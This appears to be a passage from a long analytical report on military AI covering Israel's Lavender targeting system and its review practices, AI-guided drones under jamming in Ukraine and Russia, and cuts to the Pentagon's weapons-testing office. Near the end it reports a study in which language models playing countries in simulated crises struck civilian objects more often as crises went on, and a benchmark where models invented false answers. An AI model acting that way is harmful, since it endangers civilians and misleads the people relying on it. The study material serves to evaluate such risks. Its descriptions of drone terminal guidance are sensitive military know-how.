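|---|---|---|---|
| What was Lavender? | A system that scored people and marked them as targets | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | An algorithm that scored people |
| What did staff check? | For junior targets, often only that the person was male | Whether each target met legal definitions | One piece of human intelligence instead of two; sometimes only sex, or nothing |
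| How long did a check take? | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | No figure given | From three minutes to five hours |

The times in the last row may not conflict, because Dwoskin's range covers targets from both Gospel and Lavender, while B. was describing only junior targets from Lavender. Another of Abraham's sources said only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time.

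A shortage of staff also doesn't fully explain the shortest reviews. About 300 soldiers worked in the army's target centre, according to Dwoskin. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts on nothing else, they could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people in under two days, or an hour on each in a little over ten days. They had other work, and finding independent evidence takes longer than reading a file, but the army could still have done much more checking with a modest delay.

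### Over-trusting operators or permissive commanders

Two failures could have led to the same wrong strike. An operator might have trusted Lavender despite evidence in front of him that it was wrong, which is automation bias. Or a commander might have known how often Lavender was wrong, accepted that rate and told operators not to check its output. Training and better displays may help an operator who trusts the machine too much, but they are of little use if he is correctly following an instruction not to check.

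In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, and they cite Dwoskin's investigation. Her findings contradict the idea that every review took seconds. But she also reports that some poorly trained soldiers in the army's Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, so the early reports may have been right about some units.

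The officers' own accounts support the policy explanation more strongly. Staff measured an error rate before the army approved the lists. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer said. Another defended accepting the machine's margin of error for junior militants, saying there was no time to investigate each one. B. said superiors shouted at his team for more targets. Under the rules he described, an officer with no automation bias would still have approved nearly every man on the list.

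The army's limits on civilian deaths also mattered more than Lavender's error rate. Suppose the army struck 1,000 people at home, 10 per cent of them wrongly marked, and each strike killed ten bystanders, a number taken from one officer's example of a household. About 10,100 civilians would die. A perfect list would prevent the 100 wrong strikes and the 1,100 civilian deaths they caused, leaving 9,000. Keeping the flawed list but forbidding strikes likely to kill more than two bystanders would reduce the total to 2,100 at most. B. recalled that his team found it very difficult to attack when the army lowered its limit from 15 civilian deaths per strike to five, and that the army later raised the limit again. The military denies setting such limits by category.

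The legal scholars Bo and Dorsey put more emphasis on the operators. In *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024), they argue that people defer to machines more readily when they are stressed, short of time and facing a complex problem. They add that receiving many recommended targets encourages action bias, the tendency to act even when waiting would be better. Some testimony fits this. B. said that officers checked the machine for mistakes at first, then relaxed because it was usually right. He also trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", although a system without emotions can still be wrong.

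In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia suspects a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. These explanations overlap because commanders set the pace at which operators work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias can weaken human judgment, but argues that an army cannot excuse poor precautions by deliberately shortening the time for them. On this view, commanders remain responsible when their deadlines make automation bias worse.

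Commanders can also over-trust a system. If they measured 90 per cent accuracy at one cut-off and assumed it held at a lower one, they did not knowingly accept the additional errors. The testimony suggests that they knowingly accepted some errors, but not that they knew how many.

The soldiers in the Gaza division are the clearest candidates for automation bias, since the army's relaxed rule still required one piece of human intelligence and they reportedly used none. But haste or indifference could explain the omission as well as trust in Lavender could. Trust is also not the only possible explanation for the use of a simpler tool that one soldier described to Dwoskin. It compared the number of mobile phones active in a district with the district's population, and showed a green light for a building when estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. The soldier was stunned by the method because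 it missed phones that were switched off and children who had none, but his unit had orders to use it.

### Testimony and research since 2025

The newest testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham made with Rachel Szor and showed in Venice in September 2026. Its title is a Hebrew military acronym for expected civilian deaths. Balmer reports that intelligence officers and soldiers say in the film that targeting decisions routinely included mass civilian deaths. If so, better identification of militants would not have prevented those deaths. Reiff, +972's deputy editor, acknowledges in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot* (2026) that much of the film will be familiar from Abraham's earlier investigations. The film adds detail and testimony to those investigations but does not independently confirm them.

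In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) traces the pressure for targets to the government. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the army's chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why there had not been 5,000 and said he did not care about targets. Ben Daniel calls the campaign a genocide, a charge Israel rejects, and argues that AI supplied the means for killing that political leaders already intended. Whatever the leaders intended, a demand for more strikes would push officers towards a lower cut-off.

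Legal and technical researchers have analysed the reported system in more detail, but mostly from the same journalism. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that its use led to systematic violations of international humanitarian law, and cite investigative reporting for the underlying data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian power, states Lavender's 10 per cent error margin as fact. Two years earlier, Bo and Dorsey had presented it only as a reported figure. Each time, the number seems to come from the sample that Abraham's sources described, so its repetition adds no evidence that it is right.

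Two separate investigations provide fairly good evidence that Lavender scored people and that the army relaxed its checks early in the war. The error rate is much less certain, because the public does not know who checked the sample, what they counted as a militant or which cut-off score applied. The dates are also unclear. Abraham's sources said the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until weeks later. The army may have struck a small part of the list or a large one, depending on who is right.

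## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone pilots mostly use machine learning for a narrower task than Israeli officers, who used Lavender to help decide whom to attack. The Ukrainian pilot chooses the target, and the software steers the drone into it if the radio link fails. The software is far from perfect, but without it a drone that loses its link will almost always miss.

The most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers that flies into its target and explodes. Its pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's front camera. Jammers block the drone's radio signal with noise, so the pilot can no longer steer. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment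 out to 200 or 300 metres. A drone can therefore fly for kilometres under its pilot's control and lose the connection seconds before impact.

### How last-stage guidance works

CSIS describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot sees and confirms a target, he locks on, and the onboard computer flies the rest of the way. If the link still works, he can make small corrections.

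A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law runs two algorithms, one that follows the target through the video and one that controls the drone's flight. A neural network keeps updating the target's outline as the target moves. The module costs $50 to $100. Such systems will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thinnest.

The pilot has to lock the drone onto its target before the jamming takes effect. If a tank's jammer reaches 300 metres and the drone locks on at 500, losing the link 200 metres later does little harm. If the camera cannot make out the tank until the drone is 250 metres away, the jammer cuts the link before the pilot can lock on. Last-stage guidance also cannot help a drone that loses its link soon after take-off. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian units were jamming along the front line rather than near the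 drones' targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

### What guidance adds to the hit rate

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports the results of a Ukrainian FPV team in which Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months. The team hit its intended target in 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. The other 26 per cent failed for reasons such as crashes, duds and interference from friendly jammers. Each sortie cost about $500.

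Suppose the team had fitted every drone with a $100 guidance module that saved some of the jammed drones but changed nothing else.

| Jammed drones that guidance saves | Hits per 100 sorties | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| No module fitted | 43 | $1,160 |
| One in five | 49 | $1,220 |
| Half | 59 | $1,030 |
| All | 74 | $810 |

A module that saves one in five jammed drones still produces more hits. To reduce the cost of each hit, it has to save about 28 per cent of jammed drones, or 14 per cent if the module costs $50. Such a low success rate can be acceptable because a jammed drone would otherwise crash, though an army would be unlikely to buy a missile that worked 28 per cent of the time.

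The acceptance threshold leads to the same conclusion. Once the link fails, the crew will not get the drone back either way, so letting the software try risks almost nothing if only enemy soldiers are nearby. C is then close to zero, and so is the threshold. Both are higher if the drone might swerve into someone else.

### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they come from interviews, not a trial. On Jajcay's numbers, guidance that saved every jammed drone would raise the rate only to 74 per cent, so a higher rate would also require preventing some pilot mistakes. That is plausible, because video can reach a pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle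 very hard to hit.

The starting figure of 10 to 20 per cent is also uncertain. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets and new pilots as few as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Jajcay's 43 per cent falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if he includes missions his team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Comparing novices without AI guidance to good crews with it will exaggerate the software's effect.

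Developers also claim an 80 per cent hit rate in a *Forbes* report cited by Euromaidan Press, but a Ukrainian source named Michael says there that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment can match it. If he is right, the main benefit is that novices can perform like experts, which is valuable to an army short of pilots. The standard course takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, while CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

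Shorter training could become a weakness. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit named Honchar warned in The Washington Times (2025) that operators' skills atrophy as they come to trust the machine. If Russian troops found a way to confuse the software, perhaps with new camouflage, a unit of quickly trained pilots would have little manual skill to rely on.

### Has the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on short-range drones. It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which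 fly further. Both armies were instead buying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2024 Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

The number of guided drones has since grown. Hunder reported for Reuters that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that AI guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026, and he thinks it largely solved the problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. In 2025 CSIS found that pilots of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, mostly flew the final approach by hand. By June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range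 drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

Mid-range drones such as the Hornet, a cheap American fixed-wing model that can fly 150 kilometres, have produced the most notable results. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, counts 130 strikes by mid-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. It describes autonomously guided drones as immune to jamming.

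A count of strikes does not support so strong a conclusion. Nobody has published how many drones Ukraine launched to achieve the 130 strikes, so the hit rate is unknown. The Hornet also has a Starlink satellite connection, which may keep its pilot in contact where an ordinary radio would fail. Ukraine had been attacking the air defences that might have shot the Hornet down. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) found visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air-defence systems and radars since November 2025.

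The reports that jamming fails against the Hornet come from Russian military bloggers. They have little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's performance, but they are more likely to write about drones that hit a convoy than about those that crash. An expert in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent progress more to combining drones with infantry and artillery than to better drones.

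The 2025 assessment is therefore out of date about the scale of last-stage guidance. It remains more accurate about drones that choose their own targets, although pilots' work is changing. A soldier quoted in October 2026 by Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, said that AI could detect and mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see. That would be a big advance on the cameras of 2025. But a pilot who cannot see the target cannot properly check it, so he has to trust the software's label when he confirms it.

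### Testing in combat

Ukrainian units do much of their testing after they receive a weapon. A crew flies a mission, a reconnaissance drone may film the result, and the crew tells the manufacturer what went wrong. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew near Pokrovsk that had a support chat with Helsing, the German maker of its drones. Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, performed poorly at first, and the company made changes in response to complaints. A sergeant said the HF-1 had since hit more than half of its targets in the area.

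Ukrainian companies can change their drones quickly because the parts are cheap and separate. They often sell guidance as a module that fits many drones, and use small sets of images to train small models that they can retrain quickly when Russian troops change their camouflage. They also have plenty of video to train on, as one Ukrainian non-profit collects it from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews, according to War Room (2025).

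Fast feedback does not guarantee careful evaluation. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, told the Kyiv Independent in late 2024 (*‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*) that Ukraine had no comprehensive national certification for drones and that everything depended on the unit a company approached. He described three-day packages costing 3,800 euros that included customs help, a hotel and a unit to evaluate the drone. These mostly took place in a region west of Kyiv, far from the fighting. A company could then advertise its drone as tested in Ukraine. That label might have persuaded the West Point cadets, who gave more weight to advice from an "extensively tested" source.

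In July 2025 the government's defence-technology platform, Brave1, opened a more formal route for foreign firms. Under its Test in Ukraine scheme, companies can send weapons for Ukrainian forces to try and report on. The Pentagon has also used combat testing. For a US drone project in 2025, two American companies flew drones in a jamming trial in Alaska while two Ukrainian firms flew theirs in operations in Ukraine, according to ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*. One of the Ukrainian firms had already met its contractual testing requirements.

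### Foreign drones under Russian jamming

Skydio's X2 drone met US military requirements but failed in Ukraine. The American company told CSIS that it had designed the drone to requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and met little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which made it easy to jam, and in Ukraine it lost contact with its operators. The failures damaged Skydio's reputation. This was a case of distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions it was not designed for, but it affected a radio link rather than an image classifier. Skydio says it had warned of the problem. Its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that could resist jamming, and the company shipped about 1,000 of the new drones.

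Anduril, another American company, sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. DroneXL (2025) quotes one person as saying that "everyone was having problems" with Russian jamming. Reuters found a gap between Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and how some of its drones performed in tests and combat. Anduril called the reports part of a wave of critical coverage, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. A later model, the Ghost X, fell out of the sky during US Army training in Germany.

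The reported problems with Helsing's newer drone, the HX-2, go beyond jamming. A Ukrainian document reported by Die Welt recorded five hits in 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The document attributed this to unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls. Bloomberg reported that only a quarter of the drones launched in one set of front-line tests. Its sources also said that jamming repeatedly cut the link and that some promised AI components were missing, according to RBC-Ukraine. Helsing rejected many of these findings and called the documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging.

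Helsing later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. The statistics support this, since with five hits in 14, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65 per cent. But so few flights also give little reason for encouragement. In an exercise in Lithuania, apparently after the Ukrainian trials, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so Helsing may have fixed some of the faults, or the exercise may have been easier than the front.

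Range tests can be informative if they include realistic jamming. In June 2024 the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in Ukraine without trouble. American and NATO sceptics still insisted on a battlefield trial, according to Defense One (2024). Later that year Ukrainian forces flew a V-BAT 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery for rocket artillery to strike. The sceptics were right to ask for a trial, but one successful mission is little evidence of reliability, because a drone that fails two missions in three would still have a one-in-three chance of passing.

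A good test result may also be a poor guide to how a drone will perform a few months later. Helsing says it keeps adapting the HX-2 because Russian jamming keeps changing.

### Russian practice

Russia had the same difficulties. It introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drones in the second half of 2023. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that can complete an attack by itself after an operator chooses the target.

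According to reports cited by the Institute for the Study of War, another Russian drone selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous and effective the newest drones on both sides really were.

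Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced in 2025 that a Ukrainian "mothership" drone could find, identify and strike targets autonomously with two smaller drones. But Hunder reports that Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike. Both could be true if a person approves the target before the attack, but Fedorov's description doesn't make clear whether anyone does.

### Why crews tolerate failure

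A failed FPV drone wastes about $500, and a crew can often launch another. Infantry waiting for help may die before engineers perfect the software. In the formula's terms, C is low and W is high. Most vehicles moving within a few kilometres of the front are military, and a miss is usually obvious on video within minutes, so the crew learns p quickly and at little cost.

Drone failures can still endanger soldiers and let targets escape. When an HX-2's motor would not start, two soldiers had to work on it in the open while a detector scanned for Russian drones. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike, so a target could leave before a second attempt.

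Most of these conditions do not hold for a tool such as Lavender that chooses targets among civilians. A wrong choice kills someone, so C is high. The mistake may look like a success, because the video shows an explosion in the right place but not whether the dead man was a militant. Launching more strikes would therefore not reveal the error rate. An army that distrusts a list of names can also have analysts investigate them, whereas a pilot who has lost the link cannot steer at all. Urgency may apply in some cases, but the other differences remain.

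These conditions can also weaken within Ukraine as drones fly further from the front. CSIS describes guidance software called ZIR that recognises tanks as well as civilian cars and minivans, which armies also use. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones were hunting trucks on highways more than 100 kilometres behind the line, and on 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian truck traffic on one of these highways. Software that recognises a truck cannot identify its driver, and a pilot watching from that distance may not know who is driving either.

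## The Pentagon's testers and the staff cuts of 2025

A force that buys software to pick targets near civilians needs to know how often the software fails before going to war, whereas a Ukrainian crew can learn this about its drones by flying them. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does the final check. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts.

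### Why Congress made the office independent

US soldiers fought in Vietnam with M16 rifles that malfunctioned, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York later failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress responded by creating DOT&E in 1983. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In 1986, after a scandal over unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, which measures whether a vehicle and its crew would survive a hit. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* gives this history and was published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts.

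The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the service buying the weapon. The services run most operational tests, but DOT&E approves the plans for programmes on its oversight list and writes its own evaluation of the results, so officers whose promotions depend on a programme do not control that evaluation.

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the law requires DOT&E to oversee every programme above a certain cost and lets it add others. Cost is a poor guide to how much harm software can do. A model that recognises targets may cost far less than a warship and still influence thousands of strikes, so DOT&E may examine it only if the director chooses to.

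### What the AI manual requires

Under the Department of Defense manual that DOT&E issued in December 2024, developers may not supply all the data for judging their own models. The developer of the launcher detector, for example, trains it on one set of photographs and tunes it on another. Developer and testers share a third set so that both score the model in the same way. The testers also keep a fourth set that the developer never sees, which shares no photographs with the others and must include conditions that were missing from training. Without this hidden set, a developer could, without intending to cheat, keep adjusting the detector until it did well on the shared photographs and learn little about how it would do on new ones.

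The manual also requires programme managers to plan for the period after fielding, including which changes would require a new test. Testers are to support tools that switch off a malfunctioning model or restore an earlier version. Each model should come with a "model card" describing its abilities and limits.

However, the manual does not tell the services how many trials are enough. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, finds that each service sets its own standards of evidence. If the Navy wanted to adapt a model the Air Force had certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines to ships' turbines, the Navy would have to start testing from scratch. Courtney, a Navy officer, also complains that the manual does not make simulated attacks on a model a formal stage of testing. The manual requires them in live-fire testing, but software that only recommends targets may never go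 through that.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate q, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent for some value of q, the testers can rule the value out with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

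The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. If one does, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

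An error rate just below 1 per cent may still be too high for software that works fast. Manson's figure for Maven was 5,000 targets a day. At that pace, 299 trials without an error could not rule out nearly 50 errors a day.

The trials must also be independent. Photographs from the same flight share the weather, the camera and often the vehicles, so in the worst case three hundred photographs from ten flights count as only ten trials. After ten trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

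The bound covers only the conditions the testers sampled. If 5 per cent of 299 trials take place in snow, that makes about 15 snowy trials, and even if the system passes them all, its failure rate in snow could still be 18 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent in each of the 240 combinations of weather, terrain, camera angle and camouflage in the earlier example, testers would need 71,760 trials without a failure. The result also does not automatically apply to a retrained version of the model.

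Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing in every combat scenario is not feasible, but that simulations must be checked against physical tests. The office also plans to use more data from contractors' own tests and from early use by troops. This will add trials cheaply, but some will come from people who want the system to pass, so testers will have to check that those trials were as hard as their own.

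### Why generative models are harder to test

A generative model asked how to cut an enemy's supply route may write a three-page answer. Such an answer is hard to mark right or wrong, as Pfaff argued of military plans, and testers cannot do the arithmetic above until somebody defines a failure. DOT&E's manual does not cover these models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

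Testers can avoid this problem by counting serious violations rather than judging the quality of plans. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 play countries in 90 simulated crises. All three models targeted civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. A force choosing between these models would therefore also be choosing how much risk to civilians to accept, perhaps without realising it.

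The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of simulated civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who asked each model a single question would have missed this. But long simulations take more time, so testers can run fewer of them. If Drinkall divided the 90 runs equally, each model had 30, and even no violations in 30 runs would not rule out a true violation rate of nearly 10 per cent.

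Drinkall used unmodified models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released newer models. The study is therefore better evidence that testers can measure such behaviour than evidence of how any model now in service behaves.

False answers are another difficulty, because a generative model can write them as fluently as true ones. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. HalluLens dates from 2025, so these figures do not cover the models that the Pentagon began adopting in 2026, nor do they show how often a model would err when summarising intelligence reports that an analyst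 has given it. But Kane and Chaudhry's concern about automation bias does not depend on the exact rate, because a recommendation with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets looks like careful work even when part of it is invented.

Frequent updates make all this worse. Under a rule of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. At 20 trials a day, testers could complete 600 trials in that time. If none failed, that would be enough to show a failure rate below 0.5 per cent, but the next model might then arrive. Computers can run thousands of written questions overnight, so the bottlenecks are running trials with human operators and finding experts to mark the answers.

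### The order of May 2025

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) on 27 May 2025. It limited DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one senior executive. It ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior executives on leave immediately. Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, took over as acting director.

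The memorandum promised savings of more than $300 million a year. As justification, it said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In a public video, Hegseth said he wanted troops to "get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop.

Counts of the staff before the order differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's count of 94 staff, including 82 civilians. The cut to 30 civilians was therefore between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure.

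The promised savings of $300 million come to more than $3 million for each of the 96 lost posts, too much to be mostly salaries. Most of the money must have come from contracts, which paid for analysts and for managing test data. Warren and other members of Congress have asked Hegseth who calculated the savings and how.

In November 2025 Hegseth defended his wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops could get new weapons sooner. This is a reasonable trade if the failures appear before anyone depends on the weapon, but a fault that testers would have caught becomes an operational risk when troops find it instead. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". Military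 Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports both remarks.

### What the auditors found

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the order had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. DOT&E had regained some posts by then, reaching 45 in January 2026, and its oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes to 173. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post had risen from about two to nearly four.

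Some of the programmes that left the list no longer needed oversight. Military Times reports that some had finished testing, and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In some cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. According to POGO, it stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family. DOT&E's next annual report still had an entry on the weapon.

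The remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. Electronic warfare was one gap, and jamming had defeated several American drones in Ukraine. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. Stopping one contract cut off access to test data for about two months.

Fast-track programmes skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million to expand oversight of them. Some DOT&E staff feared that the services might choose the fast track to avoid testing.

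GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. This is only weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because a year is a short time in weapons buying and an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults. Much of GAO's evidence about workload comes from employees who had an interest in saying they were overworked, but the evidence for the fall in posts and the gap in fast-track coverage does not depend on their accounts.

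### Congress and the missing reports

In DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, Quade wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to POGO, the Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security". But in mid-August anyone who knew a report's address could still open it, so removing the links hindered the public more than it hindered foreign intelligence services.

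POGO argues that the removal breaks the law, which requires an unclassified annual report and, separately, requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress online. Warren's letter asked Hegseth to restore the links. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon still maintained at the end of August that the staff cuts would save money.

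Congress had already pushed back in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 904 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, and the team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework with performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney points out that this is too late for the AI projects already under way. Congress also asked DOT&E for a report on the effects of the reorganisation, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not sent it by May 2026.

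The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor (POGO, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill and not yet law. Its text of 8 December has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports and a repository for test data. GAO had raised the issues of deputies and data with Congress.

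### The case against the testers

Complaints about testers are much older than Hegseth's order. In 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer set up a team to examine whether testing led to "undue requirements, excessive cost, and added schedule", according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies often failed to follow good practice, such as involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations. According to Warren's letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

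Slow testing can lead to deaths. Suppose a tool would save five soldiers a month if it works. If it has a hidden flaw, it would kill 20 people a month for the three months it takes users to notice, or 60 in all. A six-month test would always find the flaw, but if the tool is sound, 30 soldiers it could have saved would die during the delay. Testing saves lives on balance only if the chance of a flaw is above one in three. If testers can do the same work in one month, five soldiers would die during the delay, and testing is worthwhile when the chance is above one in 13. Faster testing makes it sensible to test many more systems.

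Strict tests also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 200 uses fails half as often as a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures, but they then need more trials. A commander with no alternative might reasonably accept weaker evidence than either test provides.

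The old methods also suit equipment that stays the same. A rifle will be much the same ten years after it passes its tests, so the results of a long trial remain useful, but software may change before the testers finish their report. Some safety rules for tests were also written for older equipment. CNAS recommends broadening them because a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger lives as a failed test of a crewed aircraft does.

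These are good arguments for changing how the Pentagon tests, but weaker ones for cutting DOT&E. Some of the worst delays for AI come from authorising software for the services' networks, which according to Courtney routinely takes three to six months or longer. That approval is separate from operational testing, so removing testers does not shorten it.

### Testing that continues after fielding

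Most reformers want testers to start earlier and continue after systems are fielded. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon score models on military tasks before it awards a contract and keep scoring them in use. It also recommends measuring how people and software perform together. In one air-combat project, test pilots often overrode an autonomous system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, and a test of the software alone would not have revealed that. The Federation acknowledges that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests.

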